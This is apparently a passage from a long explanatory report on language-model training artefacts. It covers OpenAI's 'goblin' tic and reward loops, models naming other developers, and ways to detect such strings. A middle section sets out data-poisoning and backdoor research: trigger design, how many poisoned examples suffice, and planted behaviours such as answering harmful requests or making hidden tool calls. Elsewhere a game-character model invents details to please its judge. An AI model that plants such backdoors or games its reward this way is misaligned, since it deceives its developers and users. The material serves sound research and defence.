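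The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. They were especially common among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation, included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

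OpenAI took this concentration as evidence that the habit did not come from a general internet fashion, which should have spread more evenly. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a model that had learned to mention goblins from web text would also mention them most when its instructions called for playful language.

Better evidence came from the rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a task, a scoring procedure gives each answer a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. A reward unaffected by the words would have done so in roughly half. The figure counts datasets, so it doesn't show how much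 higher the scores were.

That explained the goblins under Nerdy, but not those in ordinary answers. OpenAI then tracked both words during training and found that their use grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. A rise from 1% to 5% with the prompt, for example, would go with a rise from 0.01% to 0.05% without it. The reward applied only under Nerdy, but its effect appears to have spread to answers without the prompt.

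### How the loop works

OpenAI describes a feedback loop, which runs as follows:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. Training makes such answers more probable, so the word appears in more of the model's outputs.
4. The developer uses some of those outputs as SFT targets.
5. A model trained on these targets produces the word more readily, and any further reward training starts from this higher level.

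The third step can make a word far more frequent than it was originally. SFT alone tends to reproduce the word's rate in the data, but training on a reward keeps making answers with the word more likely as long as they score higher.

Many training methods restrain this with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If r is an answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty, the best trade-off between the two is

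new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose each creature answer receives a reward 0.1 higher than an otherwise equal answer, and β is 0.05. The odds of a creature answer then grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A word that appeared in one of every 1,000 answers now appears in about seven. If those answers become the next model's SFT data and the same reward applies again, the total factor is about 55, and the word appears in roughly 5% of answers. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a slight preference can compound from one model to the next.

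A separate project shows that a reward can favour vocabulary at the expense of content. *Interactive AI NPCs Powered by LLMs* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to play game characters, with another language model judging its answers. The rewards rose steadily, but the results on the competition's leaderboard did not rise in proportion. In one case, the reference answer was that a guild pays gold for its quests and offers no special items, but the trained model added that some quests might include rare items or specialised weapons. The judge gave higher scores for game terms and vivid description, so the false detail could raise the score.

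Rewards may also explain older habits, such as the overuse of "delve". In a 2024 study described by Wu and colleagues, Juzek and Ward identified 21 words that GPT-3.5 overused and that had become more common in scientific abstracts. They thought training on human preferences was a plausible contributor, but their experiment with human readers did not establish the mechanism.

### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

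OpenAI measured how strongly the reward favoured the words and how much their use grew during training. It also searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". In the wider investigation, it found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The causal links between these findings are inferences. Transfer from Nerdy training would produce parallel growth with and without the Nerdy prompt, but so could another reward that favoured creatures everywhere. Finding goblins in the SFT data also doesn't show how much they contributed to the goblins in GPT-5.5. To measure that, OpenAI would have to train one copy of a model with the creature examples and one without, and the report describes no such comparison.

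GPT-5.5 provides some support for the loop. OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when the comparison left out Nerdy responses. The prompt that had produced most of the goblin mentions was gone, so the habit must have been in the model itself. Reused outputs are a likely source, though GPT-5.5 may also have been trained with the faulty reward directly.

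Outsiders had trouble reproducing the habit. *Goblin mode 24 hours later* describes about an hour of failed attempts to get various GPT models to mention a goblin in one-message chats. Yet the increase did appear in traffic from LM Arena, a site where users compare models. Both results can be true, because a word too rare to turn up in an hour of tests can still appear in a large volume of traffic.

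### The remedies and why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

After OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, mentioned goblins less often. The drop confirmed that Nerdy had been the source of most of the mentions, but retiring Nerdy didn't change what the model had learned. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data containing the creature words.

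These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the ban, for users who like the goblins.

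An instruction like this works only when it is in the prompt. Gizmodo's *Never talk about goblins* describes chat logs posted by Barron Roth, a Google employee who was running GPT-5.5 through OpenClaw, a different agent program. At least one of Roth's agents had used "goblin" several times in one day, apparently where a person might write "thingy". Nick Pash, who works on Codex, partly confirmed that Roth had found the problem.

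The exception for relevant creatures lets the model use the word when, for example, a user is programming a fantasy game. But it also relies on the model that has the habit to decide when a creature is relevant.

### Models that give another company's name

A model trained on another model's outputs can pick up its name as well as its phrasing. In December 2024, TechCrunch's *Why DeepSeek's new AI model thinks it's ChatGPT* reported that DeepSeek-V3 identified itself as ChatGPT. When asked about DeepSeek's programming interface, it gave instructions for OpenAI's, and some of its jokes matched GPT-4's down to the punchlines. When users wrote in Mandarin, Google's Gemini identified itself as a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu.

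"I am ChatGPT" is true when ChatGPT writes it, but in another model's training targets it is an artefact that reflects only where the text came from. If that model then produces the sentence for a user, it is wrong even the first time, unlike a goblin metaphor.

Several surveys have since counted such answers. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found identity confusion in seven of 27 models. *Just Ask* (2026), a study of how to extract models' hidden instructions, found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. *Some models don't identify with their official name* covers 102 models in March 2026. It reports in one place that 36 of them named another model at least once, and in another that 38 did. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate, at 77%, followed by Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 39%. The rate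 for the original DeepSeek-V3 was 16%.

The largest of these surveys, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, tested 190 models in the summer of 2026. About 60% gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. Across all models, about 8% of answers gave a wrong name.

The rise from 26% to 60% doesn't show that the problem is spreading, because the later survey collected more answers from each model. The summer 2026 survey asked each model eight short questions in eight languages, five times each, for 320 answers. A model that gives a wrong name in 0.3% of its answers has a 62% chance of doing so at least once in that many. The same model would have had about a 15% chance in the March survey, which made 56 requests per model. The rate per answer is a better guide, and it varies greatly between models.

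The rate of wrong names also varies with language. Overall, it was lowest for English prompts and highest for Japanese ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models often did so in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. The survey excluded services that appeared to add hidden instructions, because those instructions could have supplied a name or masked one.

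### Copied outputs or ordinary web text

One explanation for the wrong names is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. Developers have a motive to do this because it is a cheap way to acquire a stronger model's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes three campaigns that used fraudulent accounts and proxy services to collect Claude's answers. Anthropic named three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and put the total at more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts.

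In July 2026 the White House also accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation. The ministry also called distillation widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

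The other explanation is that the web is now full of chatbot text, so a developer can train on another model's outputs without meaning to. The best evidence comes from *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, which examines OLMo-3, a model with public training data. OLMo-3's general training text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times. Before any fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter base model identified itself as a GPT model in 25.6% of answers to identity questions and as Claude in 4.0%. After fine-tuning on answers written by people, the GPT share rose to 45.5%. Learning to respond as an assistant was enough to raise it, without any answers collected from ChatGPT, because ChatGPT was the best-known assistant in the training text.

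The same experiment shows that training on another model's outputs also affects how a model identifies itself. The researchers fine-tuned the base model on 1,000 answers to everyday questions, after removing every example that mentioned a model or an AI company. When the answers came from GPT-4o, the model identified itself as GPT 70.5% of the time. When they came from Claude Sonnet 4, it identified itself as Claude 52.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% after training on the human answers.

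No target contained the name, so the model must have inferred it from the writing. When the researchers had Sonnet's answers rewritten in broken "caveman" English, the effect almost disappeared in two of three models and fell by more than half in the third. Base models with more recent training text generally showed stronger effects, probably because that text contains more chatbot writing with the chatbot's name attached. The researchers ran each set-up only once, with 22 questions asked eight times, but a jump from 2.8% to 52.8% is too large to be sampling chance.

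The two explanations work together. A model learns from web text which name belongs to which style, and it learns the style itself from another model's outputs. Distillation could therefore explain why a model calls itself Claude even if its developer had replaced "Claude" with the model's own name throughout the data. The style would remain, and a thousand answers in that style can be enough to make the model use the name "Claude".

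The wrong names a model gives can hint at the cause. General web text should favour ChatGPT, as it did in OLMo-3. But when Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude in about 95% to 100% of cases. Something must have tilted their training towards Claude, and Claude's own outputs are the obvious candidate. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name 88% of the time but spread its answers over more than a dozen identities, which looks more like the model lacked an identity than copied one. Web text is also a better explanation than copied outputs for Claude's occasional claims in Chinese to be DeepSeek or Qwen, since Chinese text about chatbots is more likely to mention those models.

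Li and colleagues rejected copying as an explanation because the confused models' outputs differed statistically from those of the models they claimed to be. This difference is good evidence that the confused models were not renamed copies, but much weaker evidence against distillation, because a model trained partly on another's answers would also produce different outputs overall.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how loosely a name can be connected to the rest of a model's behaviour. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that K3 called itself Claude in four of ten runs on July 17, 2026. With so few runs, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 17% to 69%. The researchers also counted expressions in the answers K3 and two other models gave when a prompt offered a reward for lying:

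| Share of answers containing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preface such as "I want to be direct with you" | 88% | 0% | 11% |
| "genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 56% |
| "I appreciate" | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| A long dash | 0% | 92% | 95% |

K3 used Claude's name but little of this phrasing, and its punctuation resembled GPT-5.2's. The researchers picked the expressions by hand, so the table is only a rough comparison. A model can also adopt Claude's name without its opinions. In the fine-tuning experiment, a Qwen model that had learned to call itself Claude in 40.3% of answers still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China in all five samples, although Claude had called the island's status contested.

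The researcher Ryan Greenblatt also found that K3, when given the beginning of its answer, sometimes completed it with a dated product code such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". Real Claude models never give such codes for themselves, so Claude's ordinary answers are an unlikely source. K3 may have learned the codes from general web text, since they appear in program code there, or from labels on a collection of Claude's outputs, which would suggest distillation. A wrong name is therefore a reason to examine a developer's data, but account records like Anthropic's are much stronger evidence of copying.

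A wrong name is easier to correct than a verbal tic, because a developer knows the right answer and can train on it or put it in the system prompt. On July 20, three days after the first test, K3 gave its own name in all ten runs, and the researchers suspect Moonshot had changed something on its servers. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) found in December that the newest Claude and OpenAI models generally name the right family without a system prompt, but they can't identify their own version.

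## How many contaminated examples it takes

Training on 1,000 of Claude's answers made a base model call itself Claude about half the time, while 28 tags among 52,000 examples made "nooutput" Alpaca's most probable answer to 46 prompts. These numbers measure different effects, so neither sets a general limit on how many bad examples a dataset can contain. Very few copies of a string can make it the most probable answer to some prompts. It takes more copies for the string to appear in ordinary sampling, and far more bad examples to damage a model's answers in general.

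### Three effects with very different doses

The first four numbers below are calculated for a dataset of 52,000 examples in which some of the answers are the same bad string and nothing in the prompts predicts which ones. They assume the model produces the string at exactly the rate it appears in the data. The last number comes from experiments with other kinds of bad data.

| Effect | Bad examples needed among 52,000 |
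|---|---|
| Mode for a prompt with 65,536 equally likely good answers | 1 |
| Mode for a prompt with 1,000 equally likely good answers | 52 |
| 95% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples | 156 |
| Appearing in 1% of samples | 520 |
| Damage to general behaviour, if it starts at 25% | 13,000 |

When the good answers are more varied, it takes fewer contaminated examples to make the string the model's most likely answer, as in the threshold formula, but no fewer to make it appear in sampled answers. General damage means that the model gets worse at answers that don't contain the string, while most of the training data still trains it to answer well.

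A single copy may not be enough in practice, because a model may assign a string it has seen only once less probability than the string's share of the training data. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying models during training, reviews evidence that verbatim memorisation takes substantial repetition. Apparent cases of memorisation after one exposure often involve common patterns or templated text. A short tag made of familiar pieces is probably easier to pick up than a long passage, but nobody seems to have measured how much easier.

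### Small models trained on altered answers

Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, looked at general damage. They fine-tuned 23 models from six families, with between 270 million and 4 billion parameters, on 11,265 instruction examples drawn from filtered versions of Alpaca and Dolly. They altered the answers in one of four ways:

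- Character reversal turns "The sky is blue." into ".eulb si yks ehT".
- Word reversal turns it into ". blue is sky The".
- An irrelevant answer is a good answer to some other question in the dataset.
- A counterfactual answer has the right form but contradicts the facts or the details of the request.

For each alteration, they trained separate models with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the answers altered, and tested them on 2,018 new questions. Another language model judged whether the answers followed the altered pattern and whether they were correct. Reversed text was turned back before the check for correctness, so a model didn't lose marks merely for writing backwards. The averages across models were roughly as follows:

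| Alteration | Answers that follow the pattern | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Characters reversed | Nearly all, from 25% contamination | Almost none, from 25% |
| Words reversed | Nearly all, from 25% contamination | 45% at 25%, then fewer |
| Counterfactual | Levels off at about 70% | About 25%, even at high contamination |
| Irrelevant | Rises slowly, nearly all only at 100% | Falls slowly from 80% to none |

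The threshold for both kinds of reversal is at or below 25%, while irrelevant answers dominate only when they make up nearly all of the data. Many models also learned the counterfactual pattern at 25%.

At 25% contamination, the models reversed nearly all of their answers, whereas a model that matched its data would reverse only a quarter. The explanation suggested for the empty Cantonese reasoning blocks may also apply here, because reversed answers usually start with the same token, a full stop. If the most common first token among the unaltered answers has a probability of 10%, the full stop becomes more likely than that token at about 9% contamination. This explanation works only if the models answered by greedy decoding or at a low temperature.

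The study doesn't show what happens below 1%. Its lowest dose is about 2,800 examples, while 1% of the dataset would be 113, and contamination at the rate of Alpaca's tag would be six. For the reversals, the effect is already near its maximum at the lowest dose, so the results fit a steady rise from zero and a sudden jump at 5% equally well. Scaria and colleagues also took their baseline from existing instruction-tuned models and didn't fine-tune any on the unaltered answers, so some of the loss at 25% could come from the fine-tuning itself. Because every reversed answer is a different string, the experiment measures how readily a model learns a rule, not how much probability it gives to one fixed answer.

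Other estimates of how much bad data causes general damage are also far above the rate of Alpaca's tag, though they vary with the kind of bad data. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with different mixtures of good and bad answers. Harmful answers to unrelated questions appeared when 25% of the examples were subtly wrong health advice, but only at 75% when the bad examples were insecure code. In *CANARY* (2026), a test based on generated text first detected the effect of harmful medical advice at 7.5% contamination. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) also fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*. Their abstract reports dramatic damage to performance at 10–25% incorrect data, but their results section reports insignificant effects.

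The threshold also depends on the test prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports mixtures in which 20% of the examples were insecure code. Under a system prompt about coding, which resembled the bad examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. A developer who tests only ordinary questions could conclude that the dataset is harmless.

### The 250-document result

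Far fewer examples can be enough if someone plants them deliberately. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data, that is, by adding examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned examples has to grow with the dataset. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data and repeated each set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

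Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger `<SUDO>`, then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model with the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50.

With 250 documents, models of every size easily passed this mark, with increases of more than 200 by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell about twentyfold with little change in the effect.

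In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a three-word trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. This worked more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The formula they fitted to these results implies that a dataset 100 times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples, though they caution that other formulas could fit as well.

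Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. A backdoor learned in general training also has to survive the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a more complex behaviour in a four-billion-parameter model, with poisoned text making up 0.01% or 0.0005% of the general training data. After the later stages, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts.

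### Why a trigger makes a string easier to learn

Suppose a string follows a certain cue in k training examples, and the same cue appears with ordinary answers in c others. A model that matches its data gives the string a probability of

k/(k + c)

whenever the cue is present. An attacker chooses a trigger that never occurs in clean data, so c is zero and the probability is one, no matter how large the rest of the dataset is. An accidental string scattered over unrelated prompts has no such cue. Every ordinary example then counts against it, so for Alpaca's 28 tags c is 51,972 and the probability is about one in 1,900. Doubling the clean data halves that probability but leaves the trigger's unchanged.

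The share of bad examples in the training data matters for an accidental string, while a planted string with a trigger depends on their number. There only have to be enough bad examples for the model to learn to connect the trigger with the bad answer. Clean examples hardly interfere, because they lower the probability of the bad answer only in contexts without the trigger.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) supports this with a mathematical analysis of a very simple network. If the poisoned share of the training data falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger has to be ten times as strong for a network that can learn to detect the trigger, and a hundred times as strong for one that can't.

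Accidental artefacts often fall between these extremes. Alpaca's tag tended to follow requests that a text model can't carry out, which is a much vaguer cue than a fixed word. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) reports that more complex trigger rules take more examples to learn. The simplest rule was a single token, and most runs failed to learn the most complex one from 10,000 examples. A model might therefore need many more than 28 tags to learn exactly when text-davinci-003 used them.

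Diluting a string in more training text can weaken a model's memory of it, even when the string has a clear cue. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into general training text, repeating each up to 256 times. They compared two eight-billion-parameter models, one trained on 100 billion tokens and the other on 500 billion. At the same number of repetitions, the model trained on more text had memorized the insertions less well on nearly all the tests.

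Forgetting may explain this, because repetitions are further apart in a larger dataset. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, a one-billion-parameter model no longer recalled them at the end. The two studies also measured different things. A backdoor can weaken somewhat and still pass a threshold for success, while Wei and colleagues measured gradual changes in recall. In most comparisons between the models Souly and colleagues trained from scratch, the model with the larger dataset was also larger, which could have offset some of the dilution.

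### Experiments that vary the number directly

No study published in or before 2026 appears to have varied the number of accidental strings without a trigger in training data and measured how often a language model then produces them. The closest work from 2026 concerns planted behaviours.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned another copy of the same model, Qwen3-8B, on the resulting lists, which contained no German words, mixed with 100,000 ordinary lists for other users. Then they asked it everyday questions. These are the shares of answers in German when the prompt mentioned Michael:

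| Lists from the German-speaking model | Answers in German |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18.0% |
| 650 | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 72.0% |

When trained on 5,000 poisoned lists and no ordinary ones, the model never answered in German, apparently because it had no examples showing that the name mattered. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the prompts, the rate fell to zero in all nine set-ups they tried, including some that had exceeded 90%.

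A placeholder tag probably needs smaller doses than these. The lists contained only a hidden trace of the behaviour, whereas a tag in a target is part of the exact text the model is trained to write. The experiment still shows that clean data can strengthen an unwanted behaviour by making its cue stand out, although it has the opposite effect on a string without a cue.

*SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B that tried to plant a hidden tool call, an instruction that makes an agent use an outside program. The runs varied the numbers of both poisoned and clean examples. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. That is more than ten times the number GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to learn to switch to German, so the figure of 250 documents isn't a general constant either. Near the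 threshold, success depended on the random seed.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A researcher could add the same tag to clean instruction data 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, on either random prompts or similar ones, and train a model on each version. They could then use exact search to find when the tag becomes the most likely output, and measure the tag's probability to find how often sampling produces it.

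### What else changes the dose

Repeated passes over the data can partly replace additional examples. In three runs, Clarke and colleagues showed the model 50,000 poisoned and a million clean lists once each, and it answered Michael in German 84.0% of the time. When they showed it a tenth as many lists ten times each, the average was 72.0% in one set of runs and 76.7% in another. Repetition gives the model more chances to memorise which prompts an accidental string belongs to, although the string's share of the data stays the same because the ordinary examples are repeated too. Stopping training at the usual point is a weak safeguard. According to *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025), much verbatim memorisation happens in the early passes, before that point.

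The number of examples needed depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. When Souly and colleagues lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. In the Llama experiments, poisoned examples at the end of training had little effect if the learning rate had fallen close to zero by then. Examples at the beginning were also mostly ineffective, because later clean training weakened the backdoor.

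Larger models need no more bad examples than smaller ones, and sometimes fewer. Wei and colleagues found that their eight-billion-parameter models memorised texts after fewer repetitions than their one-billion-parameter models. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) also reports more memorisation in a three-billion-parameter model than in a one-billion-parameter model. In the study of altered answers, larger models learned the counterfactual pattern better, but size had no consistent effect on the reversals.

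The similarity of the contaminated prompts can matter more than any of these factors. Suppose that 30 of the 50,000 answers in a dataset contain the same stray string. If they are scattered at random, the string appears in about 0.06% of answers to any kind of prompt. If all 30 prompts share a phrase that occurs in only ten clean prompts, the string appears in 30 of the 40 answers to prompts with that phrase, or 75%. A developer who tests random prompts would probably miss the second case, but users who write the phrase would see the string often.

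The evidence on how the string's position in the answer matters is indirect. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that models recall memorised text best when its beginning is at the very start of the input. In an assistant, the prompt comes before the answer, so even a tag that opens the answer isn't at the start of the input. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) is more relevant to artefacts. It reports that the more of a memorised passage the model had already seen, the less the surrounding text affected how it continued. This fits the copied sentences in translation, which were hard to start but almost certain to continue once started. For a tag of several tokens, most of the contaminated examples are probably needed to make the first token likely enough. As with any stray token, that takes more examples in the middle of a word than at the start of an answer.

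## Detecting an artefact from the model

A developer who tests random prompts can miss a stray string tied to one phrase, even if the string appears in 75% of the answers to prompts with that phrase. The work needed to find such a string depends mainly on what the investigator already knows. An investigator who suspects a particular string can measure its probability almost at once, but without a suspect they may have to collect thousands of answers or compare the model with an earlier version.

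### Scoring a suspected string

A language model assigns a probability to any text, including text it would almost never write. To score a suspected string, the investigator puts it after a prompt as the answer, appends the end-of-answer token, runs the model once and sums the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, including the end token. This requires no sampling, so a probability of one in a billion takes no longer to measure than one in ten. The averages that Yoshida and colleagues report for the empty output are scores of this kind.

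A single score means little on its own, so the investigator should score the string on many unrelated, open-ended prompts and compare it with a few ordinary answers sampled for each one. If any sampled answer scores higher than the string, the string isn't the mode for that prompt. If none does, it may be the mode, but a more probable answer could have gone unsampled. Beam search is a harder test than sampling because it looks for probable answers.

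It also helps to score a control, such as an invented "noanswer" tag in the same brackets. If the control is about as probable as "nooutput", the model merely assigns a high probability to bracketed words in general. If "nooutput" is thousands of times more probable, the model has learned that string in particular. Running the same test on the base model shows whether the string's probability rose during fine-tuning.

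Direct scoring requires the probabilities that the model assigns to text supplied by the investigator. Anyone can get these from a model with public parameters, but many commercial services return only the text of an answer.

The method also requires the exact string. Yoshida's thesis leaves an "o" out of Alpaca's tag, and a score for that spelling would have been misleadingly low. A score that includes the end-of-answer token misses cases where the tag comes before an explanation, as in the example about the house. The tag should therefore also be scored without that token.

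Choosing the prompts is harder, because the string may be probable only after a cue that the investigator hasn't thought of. Programs can search for such cues, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, these searches often find no triggering input. They then wrongly estimate the probability as zero.

### Counting repeated answers

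An investigator who doesn't already suspect a particular string can sample a model's answers to many unrelated prompts and count how often the same answer appears. A request to plan a holiday and a request to explain a tax rule should never produce the same answer, so one that appears for both is worth investigating. This method requires only the model's outputs, so it also works on closed models.

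The number of answers needed to detect a string depends on how rare it is. If the string has probability p of appearing in each answer, the chance of not seeing it in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is close to e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np is about 3. Seeing the string at least once with 95% confidence therefore takes about 3/p answers. Counting repeats requires seeing it at least twice, which takes about 4.7/p answers at the same confidence.

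| Probability of the string | Answers needed to see it once | Answers needed to see it twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 95 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 9,500 |
| 1 in 35,000 | 105,000 | 166,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

By the same arithmetic, a string that doesn't appear in n answers could still have a probability as high as about 3/n. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give an example in which Qwen3-8B writes code to compare two secret tokens. The comparison should always take the same time, because an ordinary one can leak information about the secret. In 2,000 answers they typically saw no failures, either before or after fine-tuning on secure code. Both failure rates were therefore probably below 0.15%, but that didn't show whether the fine-tuning had helped. They needed a few hundred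 thousand answers to establish that it had.

Choosing better prompts can save far more work than sampling faster. Suppose a string appears in 5% of the answers to one kind of request, and that kind makes up 1% of the test prompts. The string then appears in one of every 2,000 answers overall, so the investigator needs about 6,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If every prompt were of the right kind, about 60 answers would be enough. An investigator who doesn't know the right kind should use many different prompts instead of sampling the same few repeatedly.

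Top-k and top-p cutoffs can stop a model from ever producing a rare string, so the investigator should sample at temperature 1 without them where the service allows it. Repeated outputs can also be legitimate. Two questions can both have "No" as the right answer, and a standard refusal can recur hundreds of times without anything being wrong with the data.

Counting only identical answers would also miss a string that appears in otherwise different answers. Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, looked for repeated features rather than identical text in 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models. The prompts varied the type of story and the supposed writer's education, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation. A program grouped the stories by shared vocabulary. GPT-3.5 Turbo's stories repeated the same features, including characters called Amara, Rachel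 and Mary, no matter which writer the prompt described.

The domino puzzle that gpt-oss-20b posed thousands of times was a similar case, since the researcher had to recognise the same problem in different texts. For short artefacts, counting shared openings and endings along with whole answers is usually enough. For example, a tag followed by varying explanations would appear among the shared openings.

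### Comparing word and phrase rates

Habits of phrasing rarely produce identical answers, so investigators have to count words and phrases and compare their rates with those in other text, such as human writing on the same topics or output from an earlier version of the model. OpenAI got its first clear sign of ChatGPT's "goblin" habit when the model's use of the word rose after a launch.

The largest recent comparison is Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, which uses 10,000 human articles and 90,000 generated by nine models on the same topics. It identifies nearly 13,000 expressions that models overuse, 65% of which are specific to one family of models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 uses the form "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often as the human articles do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra describes what things aren't, with phrases such as "rather than", 12 times as often as the human articles.

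Druck works for Graphite, which sells services for making websites more visible in search engines and chatbot answers. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the subject. It has published the articles and the counts, so others can check the figures.

Academic studies cover fewer expressions (Juzek and Ward's covers 21 words) but can test them more strictly. For example, Wu and colleagues' second count leaves out justified uses, which a ratio to human writing can't separate from unjustified ones. The ratio helps pick out expressions to examine, but somebody still has to read them in context.

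A fixed list of suspicious words goes out of date quickly because these habits change between versions of a model. Druck found around 3,700 overused expressions in GPT-6 Astra's articles, slightly more than in those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 45% of the expressions found in either model appeared in both. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Astra also uses long dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, so checking only for dashes would miss its habits.

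This method is less reliable for rare phrases. If an investigator chose one phrase in advance and found it in 10 of 10,000 human articles and 20 of 10,000 generated ones, that would be weak evidence of overuse. But among 100,000 phrases of similar rarity, thousands would show differences that large by chance alone. Researchers therefore set a minimum number of occurrences. Graphite's interactive chart includes only terms that appear in at least 250 articles, and omits any that the human writers never used, because the ratio would be infinite.

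Both rules are reasonable for habits of phrasing, but they would hide a placeholder tag. A tag that occurs in one in 1,900 articles would appear in only about five of 10,000, and human writers would not use it at all. An investigator looking for artefacts should therefore make a separate list of strings that never occur in the human text, including rare ones.

### Sampling from an empty template

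The prompts that reveal an artefact are often those it was paired with in training. A model with public parameters can sometimes generate these prompts itself. Chat models receive each conversation in a fixed template, with special tokens that mark where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. If the input ends right after the token that opens the user's turn, the model writes what a user might say.

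A 2024 method called Magpie used this to generate new fine-tuning data. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, asked how much of the output is training data. They chose OLMo 2, whose developers have published its 939,000 SFT examples. They generated a million texts from the 13-billion-parameter version at temperature 1 and looked for the training example most similar to each.

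Similarity here means closeness in meaning, measured by a separate model that turns each text into a list of numbers. In one case, OLMo 2 reproduced a training question about powers of 12 and 6 with the same answer and explanation, but changed four of the five multiple-choice options. The similarity in meaning was 0.986, while a measure based on matching characters gave 0.699.

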